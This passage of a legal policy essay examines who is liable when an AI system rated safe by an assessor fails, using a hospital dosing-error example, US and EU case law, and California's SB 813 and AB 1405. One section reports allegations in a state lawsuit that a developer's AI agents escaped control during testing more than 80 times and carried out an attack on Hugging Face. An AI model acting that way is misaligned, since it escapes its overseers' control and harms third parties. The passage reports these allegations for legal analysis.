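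According to California's expert report of June 2025, states can align their standards, which would reduce the burden on developers and avoid a patchwork of state rules (Jackson, 2025, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*). States have done this to some extent. New York and Illinois modeled their laws on SB 53, and SB 813 directs the state agency to match existing audit standards and accept reports written for similar requirements, where practicable.

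Different deadlines are a minor problem, because a company that reports a death within 72 hours will also meet a deadline of ten or fifteen days. Different definitions create more work, because staff have to decide under each law whether an event counts. Still, this seems unlikely to be a serious obstacle for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

Laura Bennett, representing the California Chamber of Commerce, told legislators that AB 1405 was premature because there are no objective standards for judging auditors, Citizen Portal reports. She warned that a registry of auditors without such standards would promote "inconsistent or questionable audit quality" and create distrust. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, who supported the bill, argued that registered auditors could give the public the kind of confidence that audited accounts give investors.

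Bennett was right about the lack of standards. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend. Accounting had shared rules before auditors could usefully check compliance with them. Her objection is a reason to write standards, and SB 813 at least begins that work by convening AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies. It is a weaker reason to wait, because registration mostly requires auditors to disclose their methods, and people need those disclosures to judge which methods work.

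Mondaq suggests that companies may be able to reuse work done under ISO/IEC 42001, after checking it for gaps. That work need not include any measure of how often a model fails. If several jurisdictions accept the same report, a developer saves money, but all four laws then rely on a single examination, and whatever it misses is missed under all of them.

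## Who is liable when a rated system fails

An injured person can still go to court if an examination missed a failure and regulators accepted that examination. Suppose a hospital bought an AI assistant that writes discharge notes, partly because an assessor rated it well after 2,000 tests found no failures. The assistant writes a harmful dose in one note in a million. A patient receives one of those notes, suffers permanent kidney damage, and sues.

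A person harmed by a rated system must prove different things depending on whom they sue. Most of the relevant law is older than AI, and no court appears to have ruled on the legal effect of an AI safety rating.

| Defendant | Claim | What the claimant must prove | Undecided for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer or hospital | Negligence | A lack of reasonable care that caused the injury | How much testing for rare failures is reasonable, and whether a good rating justifies less human checking |
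| Developer | Product liability | A defect that caused the injury | Whether one bad output from a generally reliable model is a defect |
| Assessor | Negligent misrepresentation | A false statement, made carelessly, on which someone justifiably relied | Whether a grade is a statement of fact about future behaviour |
| Assessor | Negligent performance of a service | A careless assessment that contributed to a physical injury | Whether assessors owe a duty to people like the patient |
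| Anyone who advertises the rating | Deceptive advertising | A misleading claim that matters to buyers | How much evidence a claim about rare failures needs |

### Reasonable care

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a comparison of costs. Someone who omits a precaution is negligent if

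$$B < P \times L,$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ the probability of the harm it would prevent, and $L$ the size of that harm. Juries rarely do this sum, but it helps to explain how a rare failure can still be a negligent one.

Suppose a wrong dose does $10,000 of harm on average, although this patient lost far more. At one failure in a million notes, the expected harm is one cent per note. Under Hand's formula, the hospital need not pay a pharmacist $2 to check each note, but it should pay a tenth of a cent per note for software that blocks half of the wrong doses.

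But courts judge people on what they knew or should have known at the time. The hospital did not know the true failure rate, but it knew that the system had passed 2,000 tests without a failure. One of the standard estimates described earlier gives a failure rate of about one in 4,000 from that result, which makes the expected harm $2.50 per note. A $2 check by a pharmacist who catches 99% of errors would prevent about $2.47 of that harm. If the hospital dropped the check because of the rating alone, it was negligent by Hand's formula, even though the true failure rate would not have justified the check.

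The developer will find it hard to call the failure unforeseeable, because it happens ten times a day across all its customers. Those failures do $36.5 million of harm a year, so a $5 million fix that prevents half of them is worth its cost.

Either defendant could offer the rating as evidence of reasonable care, but American courts usually don't treat compliance with industry practice as a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a radio receiver would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied receivers, yet the court held the owners liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. By the same reasoning, a developer whose system passed the usual safety tests could still be negligent if those tests were too small.

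The hospital also can't shift the blame to the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answers, and ordered the airline to compensate a customer. If the hospital pays the patient, it may be able to recover some of the money from the developer, depending on their contract.

### An audit's weight in a California court

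SB 813 is California's only statute on how an AI audit counts in a lawsuit. According to the text on GovBuddy, having performed an audit to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The law does not make anyone liable solely for failing to meet such a standard.

This wording leaves a lot unclear. It refers to whether an audit took place, not to its result. Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI, objected that the bill doesn't explain who "identifies" a standard or how a court should decide whether one applies. It also feared that companies would feel obliged to buy audits for protection, and asked legislators to add that the absence of an audit cannot by itself prove negligence, but they did not. The law firm's summary on Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but calls the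 exact meaning unclear.

AB 1405 doesn't address how much weight an audit carries in court or whether an auditor is liable to injured people. But auditors must record deficiencies and gaps in access, and those records could become important evidence. If the report on the hospital's assistant noted that the auditor never saw the dosing-error logs, and the developer did nothing, the patient's lawyer could use that against the developer, though an audit can also help the developer.

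A judge or jury should also ask what the audit could have detected. An audit finding that a developer followed its procedures is some evidence of care. A record of 2,000 clean tests is evidence of care about common dosing errors, but little evidence of care about the rare error that injured the patient.

### Is a rare failure a defect?

A person injured by a defective product may not need to prove that its maker was careless. American law distinguishes a manufacturing defect, in which one item departs from its intended design, from a design defect, which affects every item. A maker is liable for a manufacturing defect no matter how careful it was. For a design defect, courts usually weigh the design's risks against its benefits and the available alternatives. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court ruled that once a claimant shows the design caused the injury,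 the maker may have to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

Every customer runs the same model, so a wrong dose looks like the result of a design defect. The developer could then make a strong defence by arguing that its assistant makes one dangerous error in a million notes while the hospital's doctors make one in a thousand. The patient could reply that the developer never intended the assistant to write this note, so it is like the one bottle in a million that leaves the factory cracked. If a court accepted that comparison, the developer would be liable even if its testing was excellent. No court has decided which argument is right.

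American courts are still deciding whether AI software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over a chatbot to proceed, to the extent that they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. The parties later agreed to settle. A hospital has more protection because it mainly provides a service. In *Silverhart v. Mount Zion Hospital* (1971), a California appeals court refused to hold a hospital strictly liable for a surgical needle that broke during an operation.

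The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. A patient in Germany who sued under it would have to prove a defect, her injury and the link between them, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

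The Directive also makes a defect easier to prove. If the patient presents a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and it must presume a defect if the developer refuses. The court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely.

The developer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although countries can exclude this defence in some cases. In *Commission v United Kingdom*, a 1997 case on the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice said that the defence depends on the most advanced accessible knowledge, not on the industry's usual practice. Passing 2,000 tests would therefore do little to establish the defence. If each test is cheap, the developer could have run the three million tests that would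 probably have revealed the failure.

Component makers can also be liable, so the patient could sue both the company that built the assistant and the one that trained the underlying model. A hospital that substantially modifies the assistant may become liable as its manufacturer. The Directive does not make assessors liable. Their liability depends mainly on national law, and the European Commission abandoned its proposal for an AI Liability Directive in 2025.

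### California's suit against OpenAI

In the most prominent case about a developer's duties, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026, over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

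Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. He alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and misled the public with assurances about its secure test environments and monitoring. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details.

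California Attorney General Rob Bonta is suing OpenAI and wants a judge to order changes to its practices and make it give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet tested the allegations, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

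To prove deception under the unfair competition law, the state generally has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public, but not that anyone suffered a personal loss. To prove public nuisance, it has to show a substantial and unreasonable interference with a public right. Whether dangerous AI testing could qualify is a new question.

No assessor is among the named defendants. A lawyer could still use assessors' earlier warnings about GPT-5.6 Sol to argue that OpenAI should have foreseen trouble, although an unreleased model did most of the damage. A developer that receives a bad finding and does nothing may therefore be worse off in court than one that never asked for an assessment, which gives cautious legal departments a reason to avoid assessors.

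Other state suits are closer to the patient's case. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state courts on October 14, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable users to serious risks. Florida sued in June, and its ten counts include negligence and strict liability as well as deception (PPC Land, 2026). A judgment in the Florida case could help settle how product liability applies to chatbots.

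### False statements by an assessor

American courts often follow the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of case law by the American Law Institute. Under section 552, someone who carelessly supplies false information for other people's business decisions is liable for money those people lose by justifiably relying on it. The rule protects only a limited group of people, those the supplier intends to guide or knows the information will reach.

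In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), investors lost money in a computer company after its auditor approved its accounts. The California Supreme Court ruled that an auditor owes a general duty of care only to its client. Others can sue for negligent misrepresentation only if the auditor intended to influence them in a particular kind of transaction. The hospital could sue under this rule if the assessor wrote its report for hospitals that were considering the assistant. The patient would instead rely on section 311, which covers physical injuries caused by careless false information.

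An assessor is liable under either rule only if it made a false statement. "Safe for clinical use" may be false even when "we saw no failures in 2,000 tests" is true. Stating the upper bound on the failure rate and the untested conditions, as on the label proposed earlier, therefore protects the assessor as well as its readers.

The best-known case on a rater's liability is *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969). Zayda Hanberry bought shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal of approval, slipped on a vinyl floor and was injured. She alleged that Hearst, the magazine's publisher, had not tested the shoes or had tested them carelessly. A California appeals court let her sue for negligent misrepresentation because Hearst had endorsed the shoes for its own profit, to encourage people to buy them. She still had to prove that Hearst had been negligent, that she had relied on the seal and that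 the shoes were defective.

The court refused to make Hearst strictly liable. It reasoned that a seal implies only that the endorser has tested samples and found the general design and materials satisfactory, so Hearst should not have to pay for a single pair of shoes with a manufacturing defect. An AI assessor would make the same argument about a single wrong dose, and the patient would reply that every copy of the model has the same flaw. This is the same dispute as the one over defects, and it is equally undecided for assessors.

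An assessor is not liable for risks that its rating does not cover. In *Yanase v. Automobile Club of Southern California* (1989), a guest was shot dead in the car park of a motel listed in the club's guidebook. His widow lost her suit against the club because it had rated the motel's facilities and made no claim about crime nearby. The Future of Life Institute could similarly argue that its grades of AI companies do not cover a system's dosing errors.

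### Careless testing

Under section 324A of the Restatement, someone who agrees to provide a service that is necessary to protect third parties can be liable for physical injuries if they perform it carelessly. The injured person must also show one of three things:

- the carelessness increased the risk
- the provider had taken over a duty that its client owed to the injured person
- the client or the injured person relied on the service

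The patient does not need to have read the rating herself, since the hospital's or developer's reliance on it may be enough. But it is uncertain whether a hospital's reliance would count if it only read a public grade and did not hire the assessor.

Courts have applied similar reasoning to certifiers and standard-setters. In *FNS Mortgage v. Pacific General Group* (1994), a California appeals court allowed a claim against a plumbing association that had approved defective pipes. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), a man had caught HIV from a 1984 transfusion. The association, which set standards for blood banks and inspected them, had not recommended a test that would have excluded many high-risk donors. The New Jersey Supreme Court upheld a verdict that assigned the association 30% of the blame.

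*Snyder* is a useful precedent for rare failures. Blood-bank officials had publicly put the risk of a transfusion at about one in a million, which turned out to be far too low. The association was liable because it had not acted on the warning signs available at the time, even though the science was uncertain.

In a case about a clean record, the patient may find causation harder to prove than duty. She has to show that a careful assessor would probably have prevented her injury. Suppose reasonable care required 20,000 tests and the assessor ran 2,000. Running all 20,000 would have raised the chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure at least once from 0.2% to only 2%, so it probably would not have prevented the injury.

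The injured person would have a stronger case if she showed that the assessor ignored other evidence. If the assessor had access to incident reports of the same dosing error and did not read them, a court could find that reading them would have prevented the injury.

### When a rating is an opinion

Credit-rating agencies have often argued in their defense that a rating is an opinion protected by the First Amendment. A federal appeals court accepted this argument in *Jefferson County School District v. Moody's* (1999). Moody's had published an unrequested article that gave the district's bonds a "negative outlook", and the court found nothing in it specific enough to prove false. Some other courts have required claimants to show that an agency knew its rating was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, which is much harder than showing carelessness.

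The defence is weaker when an agency has a paying client and a small audience. In *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank v. Morgan Stanley* (2009), a federal judge refused to apply it to ratings shared only with a select group of investors. In 2014, a California appeals court let the state pension fund CalPERS sue agencies for negligent misrepresentation over ratings on complex investments. Both decisions allowed the cases to continue but did not find that the agencies had been negligent.

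*Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services* (2012), an Australian case, did reach a judgment after a full trial. Standard & Poor's had given a AAA rating to a complex financial product that later cost a group of town councils most of their investment. The judge held that the agency owed investors a duty of care and that no reasonably competent agency could have given this rating. Standard & Poor's had not properly checked a key assumption it accepted from the bank that designed the product. An appeal court agreed in 2014.

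If American courts treated AI ratings the same way, the Future of Life Institute's unpaid public grades would have strong protection, and a paid report for a few hospitals would have less. A false statement about how many tests an assessor ran is not an opinion in either case.

### The breast-implant cases

Cases against the German certifier TÜV Rheinland show how hard it can be to hold an assessor liable for a failure hidden from it. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone, and French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system, a requirement for selling implants in the EU. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and never examined business records or had the implants tested.

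Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. In *Schmitt* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But a certifier with evidence that a device might not meet the requirements had to take all necessary steps. The court also said that certifiers' work was meant to protect patients, but left national law to determine when a patient could claim damages. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim because the lower courts had found no warning signs that TÜV Rheinland should have followed up. In another patient's case in 2020, the German court accepted that a certifier could in principle be liable to patients.

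A French court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013. An appeal court reversed the ruling in 2015, but France's highest civil court overturned that reversal in 2018. In 2021, the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, reasoning that a proper check of PIP's purchases of approved silicone would have exposed the fraud.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier does similar work: it examines how a company manages AI but does not test the model itself. If courts followed *Schmitt*, a clean record would not by itself show that an assessor was careless, but the assessor might have to investigate an unexplained alert in the monitoring logs. Assessors would then have an incentive not to ask for the logs, so a duty to investigate works best alongside a minimum standard of access. *Schmitt* concerned the medical-device rules of the time, and no court has applied its reasoning to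 AI.

### Deceptive claims about ratings

The U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising without waiting for an injury. It must show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them. In 2014, it charged the certifier TRUSTe with failing to carry out more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it had promised between 2006 and 2013. This charge did not require the FTC to prove that the certified websites were untrustworthy. TRUSTe settled, so no court decided the case. It paid $200,000 and agreed not to misrepresent its certification process.

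The FTC has also challenged safety claims about AI products. In November 2024, it accused Evolv, which sold AI weapon scanners to schools, of exaggerating how well the scanners detected weapons, and Evolv settled.

A Texas case is even closer to the hospital's. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals software that summarised patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. In a 2024 settlement, the company denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it defines and calculates such figures when it advertises them. To support the advertised rate at 95% confidence, it would have needed about 300,000 independent tests without a severe hallucination. Neither case involved an outside assessor's rating.

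### The argument over a safe harbour

California's SB 813 began as a safe harbour, a rule that shields a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. The law firm Pillsbury called it a "certification shield". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the March 2025 version would have protected any defendant from claims for injury or property damage if a state-approved private body had certified the AI system at the time, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of those bodies.

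Supporters argued that independent experts could set strong standards and adapt them to new technology faster than a government agency. A safe harbour would give developers a reason to invite scrutiny. Without one, claimants can use the resulting documents against them. It would also reduce the effect of hindsight, because a jury that sees one injured patient and not the other 999,999 notes may treat the failure as more obvious than it was.

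The committee's staff replied that immunity would remove the incentive to look for dangers after certification. In their example, a company notices serious problems with a certified self-driving system but deploys it anyway, and the system kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not sue the company or the developer. Certifiers that compete for customers might also lower their standards. The Consumer Attorneys of California added that a company can already tell a court that it followed a good standard.

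The case against full immunity is even stronger for rare failures. Suppose certification requires 2,100 clean tests. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses would pass 81% of the time. At ten million uses a day and $10,000 per failure, it would do $10 million of harm a day. Reducing the failure rate to one in a million would cut the harm to $100,000 a day. Under ordinary liability, the developer could save much of the difference. With full immunity, the developer's only legal benefit from the improvement would be a rise in the chance of passing from 81% to 99.8%.

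In April 2025, the bill's author agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption. A court would have assumed that the developer of a certified system took due care unless someone produced contrary evidence. Legislators later replaced the presumption with the clause that makes an audit relevant but not conclusive.

American law on medical devices offers a possible compromise, because in practice a more thorough review gives manufacturers more protection from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred many state-law claims over devices that had gone through federal premarket approval, which took regulators about 1,200 hours per application. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed claims over a device that regulators had cleared by a shorter process, which took about 20 hours. The Court based both decisions on the requirements that regulators had imposed,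 not on the length of the review.

An AI safe harbour could similarly cover only what the evidence supports. After 2,000 clean tests, a developer might get a presumption of due care for dosing errors that occur in more than 0.15% of cases. For rarer errors, it would need other evidence, such as working monitors and a record of fixing reported failures. Without that evidence, a patient injured by a rarer error could still argue that the developer should have caught it.

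### Should assessors be liable?

Liability would give assessors a reason to resist pressure from the companies that hire them, because a careless favourable report could cost the assessor money. Four business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, have argued that auditors should face legal consequences for negligence, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). They also want clear standards by which courts can judge auditors' reports. The penalties in AB 1405 do not include compensation.

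The main objection to holding assessors liable is that damages could far exceed their income. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a limited audit costs $300,000 to $600,000. If a court held an assessor responsible for just 1% of the $36.5 million of yearly harm in the earlier example, the assessor would owe $365,000 for a single year. Nonprofits might stop assessing widely used systems, and losing even some assessors would matter because so few are capable. Commercial firms might test only what they could safely approve. Assessors might also fill their reports with so many disclaimers that a hospital could not use them.

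A workable rule would make assessors liable for false statements about what they did, for ignoring clear warnings and for concealing limits on their access, but not for a failure that a careful assessment would probably have missed. A cap on damages or compulsory insurance could keep the risk affordable, though insurers would need better data. Under this rule, the patient would recover nothing from an assessor who ran 2,000 tests properly and reported them honestly. Her claim would be against the developer, which could have paid for more tests and had the best chance of seeing the same error in other hospitals.
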